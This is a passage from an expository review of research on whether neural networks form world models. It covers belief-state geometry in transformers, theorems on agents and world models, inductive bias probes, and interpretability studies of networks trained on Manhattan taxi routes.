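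The experiment reflects this difference. Shai and colleagues found the 36 beliefs only in the activations of all layers joined together, not in any single layer. The final layer produces the next forecast, so distinctions that don't affect that forecast can disappear there. This finding is less secure than the fractal result, because joining the layers gives the linear map several times as many numbers to work with, and the controls they describe are for Mess3.

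Even for this source, a transformer doesn't need a linear belief code. Rick Goldstein chose the weights of one by hand, and it predicts the source perfectly although no linear map recovers the belief geometry from it. The linear geometry in the trained networks is therefore an experimental finding and doesn't follow from the proof. Shai and colleagues' results meet a version of the world standard, but they leave the computation standard untested because the researchers didn't check whether the network updates its beliefs by the formula above.

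It is also unclear what "the world" means here, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. A network could not learn which one produced its data, however much text it saw. Shai and colleagues expect networks to develop beliefs about the smallest such model. Those beliefs depend only on the probabilities of the sequences, so the fractal is as much a property of the data's statistics as of the source. If two states of the world never lead to different data, no predictor can learn to distinguish them.

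### Sources with several parts

Real sources have many parts, and a belief about all of them together quickly becomes large. Five parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief takes 242 independent numbers. If the parts are independent of one another given the tokens, a predictor can keep a separate belief about each part without losing information. Each belief takes two numbers, for a total of ten.

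Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built a source with five parts, three of them Mess3 processes. At each step, the five outputs were combined into one of 432 tokens. The network received only the token, with no indication that it combined five outputs. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. After training, it took 11, close to the ten needed for separate beliefs about each part and far below the 135 needed for a joint belief about all five. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so the compact code wasn't due to a shortage of dimensions.

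The researchers then varied one part at a time while holding the other four fixed, to see which dimensions each part used. The five counts added up to 14, and all the parts together used 12 dimensions. Since these numbers are close, the parts must have used nearly separate dimensions.

Next, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs about each part were no longer adequate. A genuine token carries information about all five parts, while a random one carries none. Because an ideal predictor cannot distinguish the two, its beliefs about the parts become entangled. At every noise level, the networks' internal code still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At 20 per cent noise, it stayed close to this compact form. With more noise, it later expanded again and the networks predicted better.

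For part of training, and sometimes until the end, the networks used a tidier code than the ideal beliefs allow. The proof can't explain this tendency, which comes from the architecture and the training procedure, so it is hard to derive a network's code from the ideal predictor alone. Recurrent networks showed the tendency too, but wider ones did so less consistently. The evidence also comes from geometry rather than interventions. In these sources, as in Mess3, each part's belief corresponds exactly to the forecast of that part's next output.

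Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) added interventions in *Beliefs in Feedback*. They simulated two agents, with each agent's action serving as the other's next input, and trained a transformer to predict the record of both. By the end of training, linear probes recovered the ideal belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that held the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged.

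The researchers compared the network's next forecast with the ideal forecast for the new combination of beliefs. On a scale where 0 per cent means an edit had no effect and 100 per cent matches the accuracy of an unedited network, the edits scored about 98. When the researchers mixed the old and new beliefs, the forecasts fell in between. For these networks, the beliefs therefore correspond to variables that affect the output, as the computation standard requires. But the edits did not work well for every process the researchers tried, and the scores measure how beliefs affect the next forecast, not how the network updates its beliefs.

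One of their baselines shows why it matters to test an untrained network too. When the two agents swapped roles, a probe of the untrained network reached an R² of at least 0.83, probably because the last few tokens determine much of the belief and even random weights pass those tokens on. Training raised the R² to 0.998, a real improvement, but 0.83 from a trained network would have shown almost nothing about what it had learned.

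Separate beliefs need fewer dimensions than joint beliefs, and the difference grows with the number of agents. Ehrlich and colleagues simulated agents that pass messages around a ring, as in the game of telephone. For N agents, joint beliefs need up to 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and separate beliefs need at most 8N. With three agents, those limits are 728 and 24. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions the networks used was within one of the number for separate beliefs, while joint beliefs would have taken 2.5 to 11 times as many.

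The reduction in dimensions can disappear if the network sees less. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues kept the same agents but left one agent's actions out of the data. Ideal beliefs about the two agents then became entangled and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks needed 27 dimensions on average to capture 95 per cent of the variance, compared with 16 when they saw everything. The world was the same in both cases, so the right code for a predictor depends on what the predictor sees as well as on the world.

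Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint record of two sequences can be described as the behaviour of two agents responding to each other. Finding that a network's code divides neatly into two "agents" therefore doesn't show that two agents produced the data. The two-agent description is informative to the extent that it is simpler than a description of the whole.

### From artificial sources to natural text

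All three studies used small transformers and artificial sequences. The sources in the 2024 study by Shai and colleagues had three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token, whereas language models use vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs for natural text, and these would have more dimensions than a residual stream, so a language model could at best contain a compressed version. In 2026, Shai and colleagues called it only "plausible" that larger models also keep separate beliefs about separate parts of the world. They based this on the argument that models trained on huge datasets would otherwise run out of dimensions, not on observations of such a code.

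Natural text provides some indirect evidence. Pal and colleagues found in 2023 that single activation vectors in a language model contain information about several upcoming tokens, and that the more distant ones are easiest to predict from the middle layers. Belief states would produce this pattern if the final layer discarded information not needed to predict the next token. But a model could also carry some information about later tokens without having anything close to a complete belief state.

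The theory is easier to apply to board games. In chess, the moves so far determine the position, so an ideal predictor assigns it probability 1 and the belief state is the position itself. Shai and colleagues suggest that this explains why networks trained on game records contain the state of the board.

### Training a network to have belief states

Teoh and colleagues start from the point that ordinary training on the next token doesn't guarantee belief states in a transformer. Because the network can look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them, nothing forces it to gather what it knows into one place. Their remedy, next-latent prediction, trains the transformer together with a small second network, the dynamics model. At each position t, the transformer's last layer produces a list of activations h_t. The dynamics model receives h_t and the next token, and has to predict h_{t+1}. Training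 minimizes

L = L_token + λ₁L_state + λ₂L_forecast.

The first term is the usual penalty for bad predictions of the next token. The second measures how far the predicted h_{t+1} is from the actual one, and the third measures how much the forecasts made from these two differ. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the new terms. Activations would be easy to predict if they were all the same, so to avoid encouraging this, the procedure adjusts the prediction towards the actual h_{t+1} and never the reverse. After training, the transformer can run without the dynamics model.

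Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction become perfect, h_t is a belief state. The network can compute the next token's probabilities from h_t. The dynamics model can then compute h_{t+1} from h_t and that token, h_{t+1} gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on. So h_t must contain everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the code is compact, because activations that recorded the entire past would also satisfy it. Any compactness has to come from the network's limited width and the course of training.

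In practice, the method does seem to help networks gather information about the future. It gave a network trained on taxi routes a more coherent map. In a puzzle where a model combines given numbers to reach a target, it raised the share of correct solutions from 33.1 to 54.8 per cent when the model was trained to predict one state ahead. On a collection of synthetic short stories, linear probes predicted tokens up to 20 positions ahead better from the activations of a network trained with the method than from those of an ordinary transformer.

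The gains were smaller on natural text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Adding next-latent prediction two steps ahead raised average accuracy on standard tests from 58.82 to 59.21 per cent. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, got slightly worse, rising from 10.52 to 10.88 on the web pages and from 17.93 to 18.44 on Wikipedia.

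In a more telling test, the dynamics model ran ahead by itself and drafted several tokens for the transformer to check. On Wikipedia text, the transformer accepted an average of 4.59 drafted tokens per round, although training had covered only two steps. So the activations carry usable information about what comes later, and a small network can predict how they change from token to token. It is unknown whether they are belief states, because there are no ideal beliefs about web pages to compare them with.

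### What an agent's choices reveal

A second group of proofs concerns action. In this setting an agent is any system that takes a goal and the history so far and chooses the next action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent's choices reveal how its environment works if the agent can reach a wide enough range of goals. They assume that:

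- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules don't change over time.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent always sees the full state of the environment and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal that consists of up to n steps in a given order, or of a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

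Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For any n above 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.011 for goals of 5,001 steps. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. That model may still be poor for rare events, because when P is tiny, the permitted error can be many times larger than P.

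The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. For example, suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7 and then falls shut again. The investigator gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or turn right first and then have the door open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so a competent robot picks the likelier outcome, turning right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. The investigator raises k step by step, and the robot's choice changes at about 70, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The investigator only needs to see the first action, so the robot never has to push the door. If δ is above zero, the robot may sometimes take the slightly worse bet, which makes the switching point less precise.

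If a short-sighted agent's goals all concern only what happens immediately after its first action, its choices put no useful limits on P, even if they are optimal. Richens and colleagues show this by constructing such an agent whose choices would be optimal whatever value P had. This is compatible with the results on next-token prediction, where a network that predicts one token at a time ends up with information about the distant future. A predictor is scored on the probabilities themselves, at every position, while an agent produces only a choice, which shows at most that one option is no worse than another.

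The assumption that the agent does reasonably well at every goal is demanding. Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't meet it, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. But they did well on average, and the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

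### The good regulator theorem

People have often credited an older theorem with a similar result. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed pattern of responses as a model. But the pattern could be the same action in every state, so a valve stuck in the right position would count as a model of the boiler it controls.

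This criticism seems right, and it resembles the objection to idle matches between a network and the world. A pattern of responses counts as a model only if it contains information about how the system behaves. The newer theorem does establish that the agent's choices contain this information, because someone who has them can calculate what the environment will probably do next.

### Agents that use chance or see only part of the world

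The original theorem does not cover agents that choose at random or environments that the agent sees only in part. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. For agents that use chance, δ must be below ½, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would achieve at least half of the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing about the door. When δ is below ½, the investigator looks for the point where the agent's preference changes from one action to the other. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser.

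The theorem also holds for agents with partial views, even when every state looks the same to the agent and its observations are worthless. An agent that succeeds at these goals must still have chosen as if it knew the probabilities. As Cifuentes explains, the best strategy is to choose the right bet at the first step and then move at random until the required events have happened. This works because there is no deadline, so random movement eventually reaches every state. Only the first choice depends on the probabilities, and the agent may reach its goal without being able to tell that it has.

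Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the actual states. If every state looks the same, an agent can perform perfectly on goals about observations while knowing nothing about the environment. The extension therefore supports few conclusions about an agent whose training rewards it only for what it observes. A penalty for slowness might also break the theorem.

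Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, "at most 70 openings in 100 pushes" stands for a huge list of alternative sequences, one for each possible order of openings. Each of his goals has only two alternatives, such as r openings in a row or s failures in a row. For agents that don't use chance and have δ below ½, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than before.

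### Why the theorems leave the code open

These theorems recover a model from an agent's choices alone, so they don't show how a network computes those choices. For example, an agent could be an enormous table that lists an action for every combination of history and goal. If its choices met the theorems' conditions, the procedure would recover the probabilities from the table, although none of its entries is a probability. Two networks that always make the same choices yield the same recovered model, even if their activations have nothing in common. Other proofs show that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal codes.

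Li and colleagues would therefore not accept the theorem as proof of a world model in their sense, which requires a simple function from the activations to the model. To recover the model here, the investigator has to give the robot many goals for each probability and combine its choices. While the robot pursues one goal, its activations may contain only enough information to decide whether to turn left or right, so a probe could fail to find the number 0.7 even if the investigator could calculate it precisely from the robot's choices. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

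The procedure has an advantage over probes because it is the same for every agent and environment that meets the conditions, and nobody fits it to the network under study. Sutter and colleagues could get perfect scores from random networks because they trained the map for each one, which can't happen with a procedure fixed in advance. The procedure also works when the developer keeps the activations secret. But it may miss knowledge in an agent that plans badly, since the agent's choices would not reflect what it has learned, and a probe might still find that knowledge.

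Richens and colleagues also argue that it is circular to use interventions to show that a network has a world model, because an investigator who expects the network to respond sensibly to an edited state has already assumed that it has a causal model. This would be a fair criticism of someone who took the sensible response for granted. But an experiment such as the belief edits of Ehrlich and colleagues tests the assumption, because it could have failed, and for some processes it did.

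How much of the world an agent must model also depends on what it has to do. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Reaching many goals in one fixed environment requires less causal knowledge. If two properties of the environment always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. If someone then altered one of them from outside, the agent would need to know.

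## Behavioural tests, and what they missed in one network

Few trained networks clearly meet the conditions of the theorems about agents, so researchers usually have to test whether a network's behaviour fits the structure of a world. For a network trained on a board game, the easiest test is whether the move it rates most likely is legal. A network that never made a mistake about legal moves would have the rules exactly right, but a network can make very few mistakes without any information about the board.

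*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. A difference between two positions may not affect which moves are legal until hundreds of moves later. An investigator therefore has to examine longer stretches of behaviour, or teach the network a new task and see how it generalizes.

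### Guessing from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues teach the network new tasks. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it never examines the activations. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some answers over others when the examples fit more than one.

The investigator first postulates a set of states and a function φ that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, for example, the inputs are sequences of moves and the states are positions on the board. The investigator gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, trains a copy of the network briefly on a small sample of labelled inputs, and records its guesses for other inputs. Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 100 datasets of 100 examples each. If m_D(x) is the guess for input x after training on dataset D, the two scores are

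R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB measures how well the guesses respect states, meaning that inputs in the same state get the same guess. D-IB measures how well the guesses distinguish states.

Suppose a lamp is initially off and each press of a button switches it. The inputs are one to four presses, with one and three leaving the lamp on and two and four leaving it off. There are four ways to label the two states. In each case, a network is given the labels for one and two presses and has to predict the other two. One network labels each input by the lamp's final state. Another copies the label of the nearest number it was given, so it gives three and four presses the label for two.

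| Labels for "on" and "off" | Guesses for 1, 2, 3, 4 presses, following the lamp | Guesses following the nearest number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Inputs 1 and 3 share a state, as do inputs 2 and 4, so there are eight same-state comparisons over the four datasets. The lamp network's guesses agree in all eight, so its R-IB is 1. The other four pairs have different states, so there are 16 different-state comparisons. The lamp network's guesses differ in eight of them, so its D-IB is 0.5. No learner that follows the lamp could have a higher D-IB, because the two states get the same random label half the time. The nearest-number network's guesses agree in six of the eight same-state comparisons and differ in four of the 16 different-state ones, so its R-IB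 is 0.75 and its D-IB is 0.25.

Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is the best value. In the example, we can do this by doubling D-IB and setting the zero point of R-IB at 0.5, the value coin flips would achieve. The lamp network then scores 1 on both, and the other network scores 0.5 on both. We need both scores because a network that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB, and one that flips coins gets a perfect D-IB.

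### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. They trained copies of the network on small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state, and compared the copies' predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the state directly. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

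They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They then ran symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they ran the search on the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

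The five formulas don't show that the network stores five laws. Symbolic regression returns some formula even for numbers that are mostly error, so the result shows only that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law. The test could also have been unfair, because a planet's own mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers allowed for this by giving the network the force at two moments in each test orbit, so that only the distance could change the answer. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass. Symbolic regression then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although it correctly makes force grow with mass and shrink with distance.

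In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as those for distant ones. In the trained network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these codes with an R² of only about 0.86, and Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate gravity without reliable distances. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the network predicted positions far more precisely than the probe recovered them. Later layers may refine the positions, or the codes may store them in a form that a linear probe misses.

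Liu and colleagues' own experiments make a stronger case for the computation standard. They gave a transformer plain coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, its activations represented forces, as in Newton's theory. The ellipse and the force are both real properties of an orbit, so we can't use the world standard to decide which of them a good predictor should represent. Under the computation standard, the answer depends on how many past positions the network receives.

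### Legal moves instead of boards

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to two simpler worlds, a lattice and Othello, using five kinds of network. The lattice is a line of up to five squares, where each move goes left, goes right or stays put, and stepping off either end is illegal. With five squares, every network's top prediction was always legal, but R-IB ranged from 0.48 for the transformer to 0.78 for an older recurrent design, and D-IB ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Scores were higher on shorter lines. In Othello, at least 99.2 per cent of top predictions were legal, while R-IB ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 and D-IB from 0.61 to 0.80.

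The networks seem to group positions partly by which moves are legal next. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for Othello boards that differed but permitted the same moves, and 0.63 for boards that permitted different moves. The difference went the same way for all five kinds of network in both worlds. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Next-move training directly rewards information about which moves are legal, but a player would need the rest of the board to count the discs.

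The scores matter more if they predict performance on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello networks to judge which player had more discs, which half of the board held more black discs, and whether black had more discs along the edges. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance. They concluded that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better.

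However, they reported these correlations without a plus or minus sign. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores gives −0.96 for accuracy on the edge task, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. Most of this correlation comes from one untrained recurrent network. Its guesses were close to random, which gave it a D-IB of 0.99 and a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio exceeded 5. But comparing trained and untrained networks of the same kind doesn't support the claim either. For all five kinds, training on Othello games improved performance on all three tasks and lowered D-IB.

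The scores also depend on the training procedure. Increasing the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500 raised the Othello transformer's D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowered its R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58. So the inductive bias probe measures how a network generalizes from a given number of examples under a given procedure. A low score doesn't show that the activations lack the state, since brief training may fail to use information the activations contain.

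### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues examines longer stretches of behaviour instead. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and took the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination, a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east", and an end marker. The network never saw a map or a coordinate. They built three training sets:

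- *Shortest paths* contained 2.9 million rides, each following the shortest route between a real pickup and drop-off.
- *Noisy shortest paths* contained 31 million rides, with simulated traffic that changed which route was best.
- *Random walks* contained 91 million rides that started anywhere, took random legal turns and gave the place where they happened to stop as the destination.

All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Each network's top prediction for the next turn was legal at least about 99 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. A linear probe of the last layer recovered the taxi's current intersection in 91 per cent of cases for that network and in 99 per cent for the one trained on random walks.

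Vafa and colleagues based a stricter test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about machines with finitely many states. The theorem implies that if such a machine has no redundant states, then for any two different states, some continuation, perhaps a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other. Two routes that lead to the same state must permit exactly the same continuations. For taxi rides, the state is the current intersection together with the destination.

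The compression test checks whether a network treats two routes to the same state alike. The investigator lets the network produce 30 continuations after one route, then checks whether each move in them still has a probability above 1 per cent after the other route. If any move does not, the pair of routes fails. The network trained on random walks passed for 50 per cent of states, and the other two networks passed for 10 and 5 per cent.

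This is a very strict test. With 30 continuations of 40 moves each, there are 1,200 moves to check, so a network that fell below the threshold only once in 2,000 moves, independently each time, would still fail 45 per cent of pairs. The score also depends on the threshold. In a smaller run, the random-walk network scored 0.16 with a threshold of 10 per cent and 0.99 with a threshold of one in a million, but at the lower threshold it accepted so many moves that it no longer distinguished different states.

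The distinction test takes routes that lead to different states and compares the shortest continuations that separate them. At the 1 per cent threshold, the network trained on random walks identified essentially all of these continuations, while the one trained on shortest paths identified only 20 per cent.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of each network's rides. Their procedure used a true street wherever it could and added a false one only when a ride made an illegal turn. Even the random-walk network's map was a tangle, with streets labelled north-west that ran east and others that would have to pass above the city. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct rides at the network's error rate. The map from these rides was much closer to the real one.

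The networks also performed badly when forced to take detours. At each move, the researchers had a 75 per cent chance of replacing the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked least likely. The random-walk network completed 51 per cent of these rides, and the other two completed none. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City."

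### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations inside the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many rides at the moment the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections to get one direction per intersection. They identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was correct at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

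To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at X, they changed the activation h at layer 11 to

h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X,

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. The edit succeeded if the network's next move was the one that leads from T to the destination. Of the 4,202 intersections that they could test, 94.0 per cent succeeded in more than half their scenes. In a sample of 200 scenes, the success rate was 93 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for directions of random intersections and zero without an edit. So these directions meet the computation standard for at least one kind of decision, the last move before the destination.

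A map shows which intersections are connected, so a list of intersections isn't enough. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets. They also trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass moves to predict where that move would lead. On intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time, against 0.03 per cent with shuffled answers.

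The network also updates the taxi's position as the ride proceeds, rather than recomputing it from the whole list of turns. When the researchers erased position information from the activations at earlier points of rides with 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Accuracy recovered to 91.7 per cent when they kept the last six positions. Erasing information about the earlier moves made almost no difference. The network's internal transitions therefore follow those of the streets, as a world model in the fuller sense requires.

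Choosing a good turn depends on a separate mechanism that Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass. It occupies a plane in activation space, where the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the angle themselves, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction. When they removed the plane, more than 99 per cent of moves remained legal, but only 23 per cent of the longest rides reached their destination, down from 94 per cent. Removing a random plane had no such effect.

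### Where the rides go wrong

The network takes impossible turns despite having such a good map, and Beckmann and colleagues attribute this to superposition. The directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly in a small part of the residual stream, with 90 per cent of their variance in 244 dimensions. On average, the angle between an intersection's direction and the direction nearest to it is 48.1°, an overlap of about 0.67. So if the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 360, the signal along the neighbouring direction is about 240, and noise has to make up the difference of 120 before the wrong intersection has the stronger signal. If the true signal drops to 171, the difference is only about 57.

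The signal drops most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up only 0.1 per cent of training-style rides, whose destinations are typically nine moves from the start. In rides like those used to draw the map, where the typical distance was 32 moves, they made up 5.4 per cent of situations but accounted for 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves.

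Most of the illegal moves fell into four groups:

- In 25 per cent, the most active intersection was a wrong one whose direction overlapped with the right one.
- In 24 per cent, the right intersection was the most active, but several wrong ones together still promoted an illegal turn.
- In 29 per cent, the signal was so weak that the most active intersection had almost nothing in common with the right one.
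- In 16 per cent, a feature that promotes giving up was active far from the destination, and the position code was unusually noisy.

Editing the activations supported this diagnosis. Clearing the noise from the position code cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the group. The diagnosis also makes the tangled map less surprising. A network that misrepresents its position may continue from the wrong intersection, whereas a random error in the control changed only one turn and left the rest of the ride correct.

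The compression test measured something other than what its design suggests. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, as the continuations led into long, unfamiliar rides. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. A poor network can also pass the test by allowing the same wrong turns after both routes. A smaller network scored 0.40 very early in training, when only 1.8 per cent of its rides stayed on the streets.

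This doesn't refute Vafa and colleagues' claim as they define it. They count a network as recovering a world only if it permits exactly the continuations that are legal in that world, and the random-walk network doesn't. The failures they found with detours also matter to anyone who needs reliable navigation. But for this network, incoherent behaviour doesn't show that the internal map is incoherent. A behavioural failure shows that something goes wrong between the input and the output, and finding out what requires decoding and interventions.

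It is less certain how much of the failure comes from losing the position. Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, using their own knowledge of where the taxi was. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. The repair was still far from complete. A single edit at one layer may not clear all the interference, or the network may have other weaknesses on long rides.

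The partial repair is still evidence for what Williams calls success relevance, because bringing the position code closer to the taxi's true position made rides more successful.

### Neighbours with the same exits

Intersections whose directions overlap tend to share the same legal next moves, rather than being neighbours on the map. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal next moves. For 91 per cent of intersections, the direction was closer to the average of its own group than to the average of any other. When they clustered the directions automatically, the clusters matched the legal-move groups (agreement score 0.57) much better than they matched areas of the city (0.19).

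An invented example shows why this suits the network's computation. Crossing A is on a northbound avenue, crossing B is one block away on a southbound avenue, and crossing C is four miles away on another northbound avenue. The cross streets all run east, so a taxi can go north or east from A and C, but south or east from B. If the network briefly confuses A with B, it may send the taxi south against the traffic. If it confuses A with C, its next turn will still be legal, and it may then correct its position using the recent positions it keeps. A code that placed A next to B would look more like Manhattan, but it would make the most likely confusions more harmful.

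The network's actual errors fit this account. In harmless slips, the mistaken intersection typically shared all its legal moves with the true one. When a slip led to an illegal turn while the signal still overlapped with the right intersection, the mistaken intersection typically shared only a third of its legal moves with the true one. Vafa and colleagues had treated a bias towards legal next moves as a shortcoming in Othello networks. The taxi network has this bias but also keeps a nearly complete record of individual intersections, so the bias doesn't show that the finer distinctions are missing.

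The reason for the grouping is less clear. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the legal moves appeared in the activations long before the individual intersections did. After 1,500 steps, the activations gave the exact set of legal moves for 87 per cent of intersections, but reliably identified the intersection itself for only 9 per cent. The grouping could therefore be left over from an early stage of learning. The researchers suggest that training also preserves it because it limits errors. This is plausible, but they inferred it without testing it.

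The code also contains geographic information. A linear function fitted to the code for some intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of others with an R² of 0.988. For a network with random weights, the figures were 0.53 and 0.47, so part of the match comes from which intersections appear in the same rides rather than from anything the network learned. Beckmann and colleagues don't claim that the network uses these coordinates. Their evidence that it uses spatial information comes from the goal compass, which encodes a direction relative to the taxi, not a location.

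### The networks trained on shortest paths

The other two taxi networks show that the behavioural tests were not simply mistaken. Beckmann and colleagues ran both kinds of test on all three:

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where most teleportation edits succeed | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
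| Next intersection predicted by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Rides completed despite detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |
| Compression score | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.524 |

The networks that behaved worst also had by far the worst maps. They still had a usable goal compass, which may be enough for most short trips between real pickups and drop-offs. Training data seems to matter more than size here, since the networks trained on noisy shortest paths and on random walks share an architecture. Random walks visit every kind of corner, while a shortest route seldom shows what happens after a wrong turn. The Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested in 2024 also differed by training data. One trained on synthetic games had a compression score of 0.98, and one trained on championship games scored zero.

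The low figure for shortest paths depends partly on how the investigator reads the code. In a separate comparison, a trained linear probe identified the position in the shortest-path network 92.3 per cent of the time, close to the 91 per cent that Vafa and colleagues found, while the method of averages identified it 53.9 per cent of the time. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the probe's directions for teleportation, only 20.5 per cent of edits succeeded, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averages. The network therefore encodes the position, but the probe's directions are worse for controlling what the network does, even though they reveal the position more accurately.

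Better behaviour doesn't always mean a better map either. Two smaller random-walk networks from Teoh and colleagues, one trained with next-latent prediction, completed about 78 per cent of rides with detours, compared with 63 per cent for the larger network. Their intersections were about as easy to read as the larger network's, and the teleportation edits worked slightly less often on them. The smaller networks lost their place less often, perhaps because they were trained on six passes through the data instead of one.

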